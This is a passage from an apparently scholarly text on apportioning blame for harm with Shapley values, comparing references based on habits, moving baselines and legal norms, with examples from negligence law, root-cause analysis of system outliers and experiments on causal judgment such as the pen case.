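Using a distribution as the reference can give a different answer from using its mean. Suppose the other agents leave 50 units of capacity spare and B sends 80, causing a harm of 30. On past days, B sent 20 or 80 equally often, so its mean load is 50. A load of 50 would cause no harm, so B's share is 30 if the reference is the mean. If the reference is the distribution, B's share is 30 when we draw a 20 and 0 when we draw an 80, for an average of 15. The other 15 is residual harm, the average overload that B's usual behavior would cause with this much spare capacity.

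The two answers differ because H bends at the capacity limit. The harm at B's average load is 0, but the average of the harms at its two usual loads is 15. If only 10 units were spare, both usual loads would exceed the capacity, H would be a straight line between them, and both methods would give 30. Near a threshold, the distribution of B's usual loads is a better reference than their average, since B has never sent the average load of 50.

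The average of 15 also hides the fact that B's share is 30 against half of its past days and 0 against the other half. Reporting those two figures would be more informative. Merrick and Taly found a more serious case in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average share of only 3 because large positive and negative shares cancelled out, yet it had the largest share in absolute size against more than 60 percent of the individual references. They recommend looking at the spread of the shares before relying on the average.

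A small sample of references makes the average unreliable too. With 100 references, Merrick and Taly's 95 percent confidence interval for the hour's share ran from −36 to 15, so even its sign was uncertain. With their full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0 and 5.1.

With several contributors, we should usually sample whole days from the records instead of sampling each contributor's conduct separately. Suppose A and B share a capacity of 100 and take turns, one sending 80 while the other sends 20, so they never overload the service. If we sample their loads separately, both send 80 a quarter of the time, causing a harm of 60, so the average residual harm is 15. That would excuse them for an overload that their habits never caused.

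Merrick and Taly show the risk of going further and drawing only from days when the coalition's members did what they did today. In their hiring example, suppose the rule considers only whether an applicant is male. Every good lifter in the pool happens to be male, so knowing that someone lifts well raises the expected score. Lifting then receives a share of 0.05, the same as being male, although the rule ignores it. In a harm game, a harmless agent could likewise receive blame because it is usually active on the same days as a harmful one.

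### Finding the component that failed

Engineers use a distribution of normal behavior to diagnose faults. *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for explaining an extreme reading, such as a website taking far longer than normal to respond. Here the contributors are the components that may have caused the delay.

The method starts with a causal graph showing which components affect which others. An equation for each component gives its reading as a function of the upstream readings and a noise term, which represents what the component itself adds. The noise term distinguishes a slow web service from a healthy one waiting for a slow database. The analyst estimates the equations from normal operation, then works backwards from the observed readings to find each component's noise value.

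Next comes a score for how extreme the final reading x is:

score(x) = −log P(a normal reading is at least as extreme as x).

With natural logarithms, a one-in-a-thousand reading scores 6.9. To reset a component, the analyst replaces its noise value with random draws from its normal distribution, leaving the others as they were. If I is the set of components already reset, the contribution of component j is

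C(j given I) = log [ P_I / P_(I and j) ],

where P_I is the probability of a reading at least as extreme as x when the components in I are reset. Resetting the component at fault makes such a reading much less likely, so its contribution is large. Averaging over all orders as before gives each component's Shapley share, and the shares add up to the score.

Here the method has to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so the rule about averaging the shares for individual draws does not apply. In a single draw, the extreme reading either occurs or doesn't, so its probability is one or zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

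Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated networks, disturbing between one and five components at a time. It ranked the disturbed components more accurately than a simple ranking of components by how unusual their own readings were. Deleting up to 40 percent of the links from the causal graph reduced the method's accuracy, but not below that of the simple ranking. They also applied it to four days of extreme flow in March 2019 at a measuring station just below where three English rivers meet, using daily readings from 2010 to 2018 as the reference. The method attributed the extreme flows almost entirely to the rivers upstream. This check is useful but not demanding, because the raw readings already suggested the same answer.

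*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Shapley calculation with a gradual path from the observed values to draws of normal behavior, adding up each component's effect along the way. On a ranking measure with a maximum of 100, this method scored 85.0 on random networks, against 58.6 for the 2022 method. In a simulated supply chain, it scored 92.7 against 77.0 for identifying the top cause. In a simulated online shop with linear relationships, the two methods scored almost the same, at 92.1 and 92.2. Both compare the event with draws of normal behavior, so the differences in their scores probably come from how they model the system and divide the outlier score.

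Okati and colleagues object that the 2022 method is slow, needs a full causal model, and relies on predictions for extreme conditions where there is little data. In their simulations with one faulty component, simpler methods that trace abnormal readings upstream did about as well. But those methods only identify a culprit, so they can't replace the Shapley value when several contributors have to share the blame.

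How a method treats absent components also matters. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) tried to identify tampered sensors by leaving absent sensors out instead of resetting them, and scoring how improbable the remaining readings were. They prove that the Shapley value does no better than testing each sensor alone when the sensors are independent. When two sensors normally move together, tampering with one can make the other's normal reading look improbable. In some of their simulations, the probability that the Shapley test flagged the untouched sensor approached one as the tampering grew. *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (2026) finds that with strongly correlated sensors, the Shapley test can do better or worse than testing each sensor alone, depending on the sign of the correlation.

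### The habitual wrongdoer

Budhathoki and colleagues note that "normal" could refer to an ethical norm, but they use it to mean statistically regular. In their example, a rare event requires several independent conditions to hold at once, and a condition that holds with probability p gets a share of −log p. A condition that holds one day in a thousand gets a share of 6.9, while one that holds 99 days in a hundred gets only 0.01. They say that something that happens every week can't explain a sudden fall in the Dow Jones index.

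Usual behavior is a sensible reference when the question is why something happened today, and people often pick out the unusual event as the cause. But using it to divide blame excuses anyone who regularly does wrong. If the driver runs the red light every day, he matches his own past and gets no blame. If the pedestrian always crosses there too, all 12 units are residual harm. If she normally takes another route, she is the only one who departed from habit, so she gets all 12 units even though she crossed lawfully.

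Using a distribution of the driver's usual behavior as the reference softens this result, but he still gets less blame the more often he runs the light. Suppose he runs it nine days out of ten, and the pedestrian's reference is to cross as she did. The average harm under the reference is 10.8, which leaves the driver with a share of 1.2. If he had never run a light before, his share would have been 12.

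One reason to take habits into account is that other people plan around them. If B knew that A always sent 60 units, B had reason to expect its own extra load to cause an overload. But this argument applies only when the other party knows about the habit, and the pedestrian had no way of knowing the driver's.

Comparing the driver with his peers restores his share to 12 if most drivers stop at red lights. This comparison doesn't help at a junction where most drivers run red lights, or in a group of AI agents where most misbehave.

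### When the reference moves

Organisations often update their idea of normal behavior, for example by comparing each month with the one before. This can hide slow change. Suppose three agents share a service with a capacity of 100 units. Each agent's load starts at 30 units and grows by 5 percent a month, so their total load after t months is 90 × 1.05^t. The table shows how much of each month's harm the agents are responsible for under two references.

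| Month | Total load | Harm | Assigned against previous month | Assigned against month zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 104.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 109.4 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 114.9 | 14.9 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| 6 | 120.6 | 20.6 | 5.7 | 20.6 |
| 7, if growth stops | 120.6 | 20.6 | 0 | 20.6 |

The harm in month six is 20.6. Using the agents' behavior in month five as the reference assigns them only 5.7 of it, or 1.9 each. The other 14.9 is residual because they were already causing that much harm in month five. Using month zero as the reference assigns them the full 20.6, or 6.9 each.

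When the reference moves every month, each increase in harm counts only once, in the month when it first appears. So if the agents stop growing after month six, they get no blame from month seven onwards, although the overload continues. Over the first six months, the harm to the service totals 49.1 units, and the agents get the blame for 20.6.

A longer moving window only delays the problem. If the reference for month six is a draw from the three previous months, the agents are blamed for 11.1. After three months without growth, they would again be blamed for nothing.

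Root-cause methods have a related difficulty. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2025) assumes that everything except the root causes still works normally, partly because every component could otherwise count as a root cause. When all three agents grow together, none stands out from the others.

One remedy is to fix the reference period. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) describes a method that compares an old distribution with a new one and uses the Shapley value to divide the change in an average among the mechanisms that may have changed. Here the old distribution could be the one from month zero. But the result depends on which period somebody chooses. Using month four, for example, would assign only 11.2 of the harm in month six.

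A fixed period also goes out of date. If the agents grew because the operator gave them 34 percent more customers, using month zero as the reference means blaming them for doing the work they were given. An agent that joined in month four has no record from month zero. The operator could update the reference after approved changes, but it would need a procedure for approving them, and it may approve gradual growth along with everything else.

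The other remedy is to use similar agents outside the group as the reference. Comparing the three agents with each other would not work because they send equal loads. If each agent's reference were the average of the other two, all three would match their references and the whole harm of 20.6 would be residual. If the outside agents still send 30 units each, the comparison assigns all 20.6 to the three agents. If the outside agents' loads have grown by 2 percent a month, the comparison leaves about 1.4 of the harm as residual and assigns the rest. This allows for industry-wide growth without excusing everything the three agents added.

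But the operator needs data from other services that do similar work, and their owners may not want to share it. Those services also have to be independent of the three agents. If they all run the same software, one update can raise the peer group's load along with that of the agents it is supposed to check.

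## Compliance with a norm as the reference

The driver who runs the red light every day is acting as he usually does, but he still breaks the traffic rules. If the reference is what those rules require, he stops and the pedestrian crosses as she did. He is therefore blamed for all 12 units of harm, however often he has run the light before. A written rule also stays the same when behavior gradually changes. If each of the three growing agents had a quota of 30 units, they would be blamed for the whole overload of 20.6 in month six, even if every other service had grown just as fast.

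Whoever uses a norm as the reference has to identify the rule that applied to each contributor and say what conduct would have complied with it. If several courses of conduct would have complied, they also have to choose one.

### From a rule to a reference

In an example from Richens and colleagues, the harm depends on which norm sets the reference. Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs worth 1 to him. If she owed him nothing, the reference is that she gives him nothing, which matches what she does, so the harm is 0. If she is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the reference is that she hands over the clubs, so the harm is 1. The two versions differ only in her obligation and have the same causal model, since Bob has the clubs if and only if Alice gives them to him.

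By the same reasoning, Richens and colleagues find expected harm when a doctor leaves a patient untreated, against clinical guidelines, but none when a passer-by with no duty to treat anyone fails to treat the patient.

The next step is to find the conduct that would have met the rule. Some rules prescribe a single act, as some traffic rules do, but many only set a limit. Suppose the quotas in the overload example are 40, 40 and 20. A sent 60 units and could have complied by sending any amount from zero to 40. If A's reference is 40, A's share is 20 and B's is 10, the amounts by which they exceeded their quotas. If A's reference is zero, B's excess no longer causes an overload by itself, so A's share rises to 25 and B's falls to 5.

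When the rule is a limit, the nearest compliant conduct is usually the best reference because it removes only the breach. A was entitled to send 40 units, and a reference of zero makes A responsible for those units too.

A contributor that complied with the norm should usually keep its actual conduct as its reference. *Multiple Reasonable Behaviors Cases* (Gilboa, 2019) cites a New Jersey case in which a patient went blind after eye surgery. The court found the physician not liable because he had used one of two reasonable methods of anaesthesia. If the other method had been the reference, he could have been blamed for a choice he was allowed to make.

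### Reasonable care in negligence law

Negligence cases rely on this kind of comparison. The but-for test considers whether the damage would have occurred without the defendant's breach, but it doesn't specify what would have replaced the breach. In *Contrastive Causation in the Law*, Schaffer (2011) argues that the law replaces it with lawful conduct by the defendant. He suggests asking whether the plaintiff would have fared better in that situation.

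Breaking the rule is therefore not enough for liability. In the English case of Barnett v Kensington and Chelsea Hospital, a hospital doctor failed to examine a man who had drunk tea containing arsenic, and the man died. He would probably have died even with proper care, so the claim failed. Lawyers in continental Europe call this defence lawful alternative conduct. In a harm game for such a case, H(a) equals H(r), so there is nothing to divide and the death is residual harm.

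The defence causes trouble when there are several wrongdoers. Suppose two factories each discharge more waste than their permits allow, and either excess alone would kill all the fish in a river. Each factory can truthfully say that the fish would have died even if it had kept to its permit. A court that accepted both defences would hold nobody responsible, although the fish would have lived if both had complied. The Shapley value avoids this, as it did for the hundred fishermen. Each factory gets half of the blame when the permits are the reference.

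Legal scholars disagree about whether this is still a question of fact. Richard Wright holds that the causal inquiry in tort law is factual, and that courts can nearly always keep it apart from policy. Broadbent (2009), in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, replies that courts first have to choose a causal test, which is a legal decision. In his example, one assassin shoots the Queen just as a second is about to fire. Under the but-for test, the first shot made no difference, so a court has to use a different test. A harm game can't remove the legal part of the inquiry, but it separates that part from the factual one, since H is established from evidence and r comes from the law.

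Courts don't always insist on Schaffer's comparison. Gilboa cites an Illinois case in which a physician failed to examine a patient's painful eye and the patient lost the sight in it. The court treated the negligence as the cause without requiring proof that reasonable care would have led to a better result.

Gilboa mainly worries that different kinds of reasonable conduct can give contradictory answers about blame. In one of her cases, Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool. The law required the hotel to provide either a lifeguard or a warning sign, and it had provided neither. A lifeguard would probably have saved them, but a sign might well not have. Gilboa notes Saul Levmore's suggestion that a sign might prevent the deaths in only 10 percent of such cases. If the hotel can choose the sign as its reference, it gets little or no blame.

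Gilboa argues that current practice lets defendants choose the reference conduct after the event. In Castro v. San Diego Gas & Electric, a California court relied on an earlier ruling that rebutting causation under one theory of negligence is enough, even if another theory stands. The defendant can then look for the one reasonable course of conduct that would not have prevented the harm. Gilboa objects that this absolves negligent defendants who probably did cause the injury and weakens the incentive to take care.

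One of her solutions is to average. Suppose the injury would have occurred anyway with probability 0.6 under one reasonable course of conduct and 0.2 under another. Compared with the first, the probability that the negligence made the difference is 0.4, which is too low for a civil court that requires more than 0.5. Compared with the second, it is 0.8. Giving the two equal weight, Gilboa calculates

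1 − (0.6 + 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.6,

and the claim succeeds. This is the same averaging as with a distribution of usual behavior, except that the draws come from permitted conduct. It stops the defendant from picking the most convenient comparison, but someone has to choose the weights, and equal weights are hard to defend if nearly every hotel would have put up a sign.

Another answer is to ask what this defendant would actually have done. In *Loss Counterfactuals*, Teng (2026) argues that private law should generally compare the claimant's position with what would have happened without the wrong, and depart from this rule only for good reason. He calls the departures "curated" counterfactuals and complains that courts often use them while claiming to follow the general rule. He also notes proposals to settle the comparison by principle, such as Lord Leggatt's "minimum change" and Michael Pratt's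 "obedient defendant".

Teng's general rule follows the evidence more closely, but a contributor can benefit under it from its own low standards. A hotel that saved money by providing neither a lifeguard nor a sign would probably have bought the sign if it had complied. Averaging is fairer to the victims in that case, because the evidence about the hotel's preferences comes mostly from the hotel.

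### Replacing a faulty component's record

Engineers have developed algorithms for the same comparison. *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems* (Gössler and Aştefănoaei, 2014) describes a test for whether the failures of some group of components caused a system to break a safety rule. The test uses the log of a single run in which the system broke the rule, along with a written specification of what each component may do and when.

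1. For each component in the group, keep the longest opening stretch of its log that meets its specification, and discard the rest.
2. Cut back the logs of all the components to the stretches that could still have occurred if the group had behaved correctly.
3. Continue the shortened logs in every way that the specifications allow. If a component's shortened log already contains a violation, leave that log as it is.
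4. Check the resulting runs against the safety rule. If all of them satisfy it, the group's failures were a cause of the violation.

In their first example, three programs share a device that only one may use at a time. The first program must take the device within 1 time unit, the second between times 3 and 4, and the third no earlier than time 7. Each may keep it for at most 1 unit. In one run, the first program takes the device at time 1. The second takes it at time 2, before the first has released it, and the third takes it at time 6. The second and third both break their specifications, but only the second causes a clash, so the method blames only the second.

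Correcting only the second program's log would not have worked, because the device's log would still show an access at time 2. The second step, which has been the hardest to get right, removes that entry. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) mentions a counterexample in which an early version of the method missed some causes because it did not fully capture how one component's behavior affected another's. Gössler and Aştefănoaei say that, in real-time systems, another early version would greatly overestimate what a failure had affected.

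In a second run, the second program takes the device on time but keeps it until time 6. The third program takes it too early, at time 6, just before the second releases it. Correct behavior by either program would have prevented the clash, so each is a cause. The method gives a yes-or-no answer for each group of programs and doesn't divide the blame, but its answers are enough to define a harm game. If the clash counts as a harm of 1, removing either program's failure, or both, removes all of the harm, so each program gets half the blame.

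The method also worked on a larger model, of a pacemaker. One component sent a pacing signal 200 milliseconds after a heartbeat, when the safety rule required at least 850, and another component had failed to send a signal. The method blamed only the first component, because the early pacing signal did not depend on the other failure. Each test took less than 15 seconds, which suggests that the calculation is feasible, though the evidence comes from a prototype and a single failure scenario. *Causality analysis and fault ascription in component-based systems* (2020) observes that most of this literature relies on toy examples, and instead sets out formal properties that any procedure for constructing the imagined runs should have.

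The fourth step treats multiple compliant behaviors as the ruling in Castro does. One permitted continuation that still breaks the safety rule clears the group. A loose specification therefore makes a component more likely to be cleared, because it allows more continuations, any of which might be unsafe. Wang, Sokolsky and colleagues (2015) find that the analysis is more precise if the analyst can emulate the components instead of relying on their specifications. Emulating a component corresponds to asking what a defendant would actually have done.

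### Missing, conflicting and self-serving rules

If no rule applied to a contributor, everything it did was permitted, so it matches its reference and gets no blame. If the operator in the overload example had never set quotas, the whole overload of 30 would be residual.

A general standard of care can fill the gap. Gilboa refers to the Hand formula, named after an American judge, under which a person is negligent if they fail to prevent an injury that would have cost less to avoid than it did to suffer. Suppose A and B could each have cut their load by 30 units at low cost, and C could not. Under the formula, given what the others did, A should have cut its load, and so should B. If the reference includes both cuts, neither agent causes an overload alone, and each gets 15. Yet if A had made its cut, B would have had no reason to make one. The care required of each agent therefore depends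 on what we assume about the other, whereas fixed quotas settle each agent's obligation in advance.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose A's quota is 30 units, but its contract with customers requires it to send at least 60. If the quota takes priority, A is blamed for 30 units. If the contract does, A is blamed for nothing and the overload is residual. Where A's owner signed both agreements, we can instead treat signing the second as the conduct at issue and hold the owner responsible for making promises it couldn't keep. This doesn't work if two regulators imposed the conflicting rules, in which case someone has to rank the rules.

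One of the parties may write the rules. In the overload example, any quotas of the form 30 + t, 50 − t and 20, with t between 0 and 30, add up to the capacity of 100. A's share of the blame is then 30 − t, B's is t and C's is zero. If B's owner writes the rules, they could set t at 0 and put all the blame on A, while A's owner could set t at 30 and put it all on B. Each set of quotas would prevent an overload if everyone obeyed it, so checking that the rules are safe doesn't reveal the bias.

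Accepting only rules that were in force before the event helps, because nobody could have written them to suit this dispute. But an owner who expects disputes can still write favourable rules early. Requiring that all the contributors agreed to the rules is a better safeguard if they had similar bargaining power. If they did not, an outside standard is preferable, even if it is vaguer.

### Care beyond the rule

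Suppose the quotas are again 30, 50 and 20, and A and B send 60 and 50 units as before, but C sends only 5. The total load is 115, so the harm is 15 instead of 30. C complied, so by the rule of thumb above its reference is its actual load of 5. A is the only agent in breach, and its share is 15. A's blame is half what it was because C sent less than its quota, but C gets no credit for the reduction.

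We could instead set C's reference at its full quota of 20, so that C can do better than its reference. C's share is then −7.5, and A's rises to 22.5. A is blamed for more than the harm that occurred, because C's restraint prevented part of the harm that A's breach would otherwise have caused, and the Shapley value splits the benefit between them.

C deserves the credit for sending so little if its owner held back work because the service was busy, since without the credit the owner has no reason to do more than the quota requires. If C merely had few customers that day, the credit rewards luck. In either case, I would be reluctant to raise A's share above the actual harm. C can be rewarded without increasing A's share, for example through a discount on C's fees.

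### Harm that the rules allow

If the quotas are now 50, 50 and 20, they add up to 120, so the service would be overloaded by 20 even if everyone obeyed. A exceeds its quota by 10, and the others comply. A is therefore blamed for 10 of the 30 units of overload, and nobody is blamed for the other 20. Under quotas of 30, 50 and 20, A would have been blamed for all 30, although its conduct and the harm are the same.

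A test based only on whether an overload occurred would clear A altogether, because the service would still have been overloaded if A had complied. Gössler and Aştefănoaei rule this out in advance by assuming that the safety rule can be broken only if at least one component breaks its specification, which lets them prove that every violation has a cause. Dimitrova and Majumdar (2019), in *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems (Extended Abstract)*, likewise assume that any behavior the component specifications jointly allow also meets the specification of the whole system. The assumption is reasonable for a carefully designed pacemaker, but much less so for agents whose owners have negotiated their quotas separately. The operator can check it before any accident by calculating H(r), which here only requires adding up the quotas.

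Reasonable rules can still leave residual harm. Preventing the last 20 units of overload might cost more than the overload does, so a sensible operator would accept it. Or the quotas might have been safe when the operator set them, if the capacity was 120 then and a hardware fault has since reduced it to 100. But if the operator failed to add up the quotas, it seems wrong to blame nobody for two thirds of the harm.

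One remedy is to treat the operator as another contributor. It actually set quotas of 50, 50 and 20. It also needs a reference, so suppose it should have set quotas of 40, 40 and 20, which add up to 100. We then have to specify what the agents would have done under those quotas. Suppose B and C always send exactly their quotas. A might always exceed its quota by 10, or it might always send 60 regardless of its quota. The table gives the results for both of A's policies.

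| A's policy | Value of operator alone | Value of A alone | Value of both | Share of operator | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota plus 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Always 60 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 15 |

In the first row, the operator takes exactly the 20 units that were previously assigned to nobody. In the second, A's share rises from 10 to 15. Stricter quotas would not have restrained A, so under the lenient quotas A was excused for some load it would have sent anyway. Adding the rule-maker can therefore change the original contributors' shares as well as account for the residual harm.

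The operator could object that it had no duty to set quotas of 40, 40 and 20 in particular. If it should have set 30, 50 and 20, the second row would assign 10 to the operator and 20 to A. The operator could also ask which rule required it to set safe quotas at all, and who is responsible if that rule was inadequate. This chain has to stop somewhere, and a sensible place is the last party that had both the authority to set a better rule and enough information to see that it was needed. The operator meets both conditions because it set the quotas and knew the capacity. A legislature that passed a general law on computing services years earlier probably doesn't.

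Another remedy is a rule that forbids the harm itself. The law does this for some dangerous activities, such as blasting, where a firm is liable for the injuries it causes however careful it was. Complying with such a rule means causing no injury, so no harm is residual. This works well for a single blaster, but if three agents have a joint duty not to overload the service, the rule doesn't determine which of them should have sent less, and the blame could again fall anywhere between A and B.

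## How norms enter judgments of causation

When a quota is the reference, A's share of the overload depends on a rule as well as on what A did. Experiments suggest that people often consider norms when they judge what caused a harm, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake or part of what "cause" means. A critic could object that causation is a matter of fact, and that the rule should matter only afterwards, when someone decides how much to blame A. This objection assumes that people can judge what caused a harm without thinking about norms.

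### Oxygen and unwatered flowers

When a lit match starts a fire, nobody would normally say that oxygen caused it, even though the fire needed oxygen too. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, cite the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, who observed that naming the oxygen as the cause makes sense only if there was some reason to regard its presence as abnormal. In a laboratory chamber that technicians keep free of oxygen, a leak that let it in could well be the cause of a fire.

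A harm game matches the way norms affect judgments of causation if its reference is what is normal. Suppose a fire does 10 units of harm and needed both a struck match and oxygen. If the reference is no match and no oxygen, each is assigned 5. If the reference includes oxygen, as in ordinary air, the match is assigned all 10. In a chamber where striking matches may be routine but oxygen is not normally present, the leak that lets oxygen in is assigned all 10.

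Failures to act are more difficult. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, recalls an example in which some plants die because nobody waters them. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them. People blame the gardener and not the Queen, because watering the plants is his job. If the loss is 10, the shares are as follows.

| Reference behavior | Share of gardener | Share of Queen | Residual harm |
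|---|---|---|---|
| Neither waters | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Both water | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the gardener waters | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Philosophers have defended views close to each row. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2015) discuss a neighbor who doesn't water a homeowner's flowers during hot weather. Beebee and Moore deny that such omissions are causes, as in the first row. Lewis and Schaffer accept them as genuine causes, as in the second row, which makes everyone else who could have watered the flowers a cause too. With eighteen more people in the game, the gardener's share would be only 0.5. McGrath says it depends on whether the person was supposed to act, as in the third row. Dowe and Hall give omissions a secondary causal status, which is hard to express with a single reference behavior.

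The third row depends on what the gardener was supposed to do, which may differ from what anyone expected him to do. Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock about a neighbor who agrees to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable, and whether people could escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that the neighbor would be just as culpable, but that people would call her less of a cause because the homeowner chose someone so unreliable. In a harm game, we could add the homeowner as a contributor without lowering the standard for the neighbor.

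### Two cases with the same structure

Halpern and Hitchcock start with a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that say how some variables depend on others. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start a fire. If L, M and F take the value 1 when there is lightning, a match and a fire, the equation is

F = max(L, M).

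Under the but-for test, neither the lightning nor the match is a cause, because each would have burned the forest without the other. They therefore use a 2005 definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which allows other variables to be changed before testing for dependence. If the arsonist hadn't dropped the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the match. The definition also limits which changes are allowed, so a backup assassin who never had to act isn't a cause of the victim's death.

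Now suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote, and the victim survives. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, so the equation is

survival = max(no poison, antidote).

This equation has the same form as the one for the fire, and both variables on the right again have the value 1. The definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, because survival would have depended on it if there had been poison. Most people would say that it wasn't a cause, since there was no poison to neutralise. But a definition based only on the equations must treat the antidote like the lightning.

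*Graded Causation and Defaults* distinguishes the two cases by adding a normality ordering, which ranks "worlds". A world is a list of values for all the variables, such as "no lightning, match, fire". One world is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value in it and none has a less typical value. If each world is more typical in some respect, the two usually can't be compared. The test then has four steps.

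1. Choose the variables and write down the equations.
2. For each candidate cause, look for a permitted world in which the candidate is different and the outcome doesn't occur. Such a world is called a witness.
3. Discard every witness that is not at least as normal as the actual world. A candidate with no remaining witness is not a cause.
4. Rank the remaining candidates by their most normal witness. The more normal it is, the more readily people should call the candidate a cause.

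The only witness for the antidote is a world with poison and no antidote. Coffee typically contains neither, so the poison makes this world less typical than the actual one, while the missing antidote makes it more typical. The two worlds can't be compared, so step 3 discards the witness and the antidote isn't a cause.

The choice of reference can have the same effect in a harm game. For the fire, the natural reference is no lightning and no match, which assigns half of the harm to each. The corresponding reference for the coffee is poison and no antidote. The total to divide is then −1 death, and the assassin and the bodyguard each get a credit of one half. If the reference is instead no poison and no antidote, the victim survives in every combination except poison alone, which never arises in this game, so there is no harm or benefit to divide and both get zero.

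### An ordering compared with a single reference

Suppose every contributor's reference is its most typical conduct. The harm game then values a coalition using a world in which some contributors act as they actually did and the rest act typically. No contributor acts less typically than it did in reality, so by the rule above this world is at least as normal as the actual one. The harm game therefore uses only the kind of evidence that step 3 allows. Using absence as the reference doesn't guarantee this, because a world without oxygen, for example, is much less normal than the actual one.

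But an ordering can contain more information than a reference. In an example from *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Lawyers count Anne's negligence as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he was malicious. An ordering can represent this difference by ranking malice as less typical than negligence. A harm game whose reference is no spill and no cigarette gives each of them half the blame in both versions, because the reference includes only what they should have done, not how bad it was to do otherwise.

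An ordering can also leave some worlds unranked. This is sometimes reasonable, but a harm game needs a reference, or a distribution of references, for each contributor. An ordering can also rank Bob as more of a cause than Anne without specifying how much more, so it doesn't provide shares.

A simple revision of the but-for test comes closer to using a reference behavior. In a set of events that can't occur together, such as taking a pen and not taking one, the most normal event is the default. An act caused an outcome if both occurred and the outcome would not have occurred had the default occurred instead. The default is in effect one contributor's reference behavior. An act that is itself the default can't be a cause, just as a contributor that matches its reference gets no blame.

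This proposal still changes one act at a time and gives a yes-or-no answer, so, like other tests of single acts, it would count none of the hundred fishermen as a cause. A harm game can use the same defaults but change the behavior of several fishermen at once.

Ties are another problem. If a hotel could lawfully have provided either a lifeguard or a warning sign, both options may rank highest, and someone again has to choose between them or average them.

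### The pen case

The best-known experiment on norms and causation is in Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice, both groups take them, despite repeated email reminders. One Monday, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist has to write down an important message, but no pens are left.

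Each participant read the story and rated only one of two statements, that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did, so nobody had to choose between the two people. The scale ran from −3 (complete disagreement) to +3 (complete agreement). On average, participants agreed that the professor caused the problem (2.2) and disagreed that the assistant did.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* reports that Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment with a scale from 1 to 7. Participants gave the professor an average rating of 4.05 and the assistant 2.51, a difference that was smaller than before but still statistically significant. The professor's rating was just above the midpoint of 4, so on average participants barely agreed that he was the cause. When the story allowed professors to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant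 did the same thing and had the same permission in both versions, so the assistant's rating depended on the norm for the professor.

In a harm game that models this case, the harm is 1 if both take pens and 0 otherwise. The table uses the three kinds of reference from the previous sections.

| Reference behavior | Professor alone | Assistant alone | Both | Share of professor | Share of assistant |
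|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence: neither takes a pen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rule: only the assistant takes one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Habit: both take one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reference is absence, each taker is necessary for the harm and is assigned half of it. If the reference is the rule, the assistant matches it and the professor is assigned the whole harm. If the reference is habit, both takers match it and the whole harm is residual. The original ratings are closest to the rule. When professors are also allowed to take pens, the rule, like habit, assigns both takers a share of zero, although participants still gave each taker a rating of 3 or more.

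The story already suggests that rules matter more than habits here, since both people did what they usually do. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reports a more direct test by Roxborough and Cumby, who told participants that assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were forbidden to take them but always did. If habit were the reference, the assistant would get all the blame, but most participants tended to name the professor.

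Halpern and Hitchcock's account combines the two kinds of norm in a single ranking. Beckers and Vennekens (2015) criticise this in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* and keep the two separate. In their model of the pen case, the professor takes a pen with probability 0.7 and the assistant with probability 0.8, so the pens run out with probability 0.56. They chose 0.7 and 0.8 only to represent "typically". They represent the rule as a second, much lower probability that the professor takes a pen, which doesn't affect predictions of what he will do. Someone dividing blame can likewise calculate the shares separately for habit and for the rule, and see whether they differ, before deciding which to use.

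### Imagining alternatives

Icard and colleagues suggest that norms have this effect because people judge whether C caused an outcome by imagining alternative situations, and they imagine normal situations more often. The probability that someone imagines C happening, P(C), is higher if C is common and also if C is permitted.

If the person imagines that C didn't happen, they check whether C was necessary, keeping the other circumstances as they actually were. If they imagine that C did happen, they check whether it would still have been enough had the other circumstances varied. The strength of C as a cause is the average result:

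strength of C = [1 − P(C)] × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

Suppose the outcome needed both C and another factor, A. C was then necessary, so its necessity is 1. It is enough only when A is also present, so its sufficiency is P(A). The formula becomes

strength of C = 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A).

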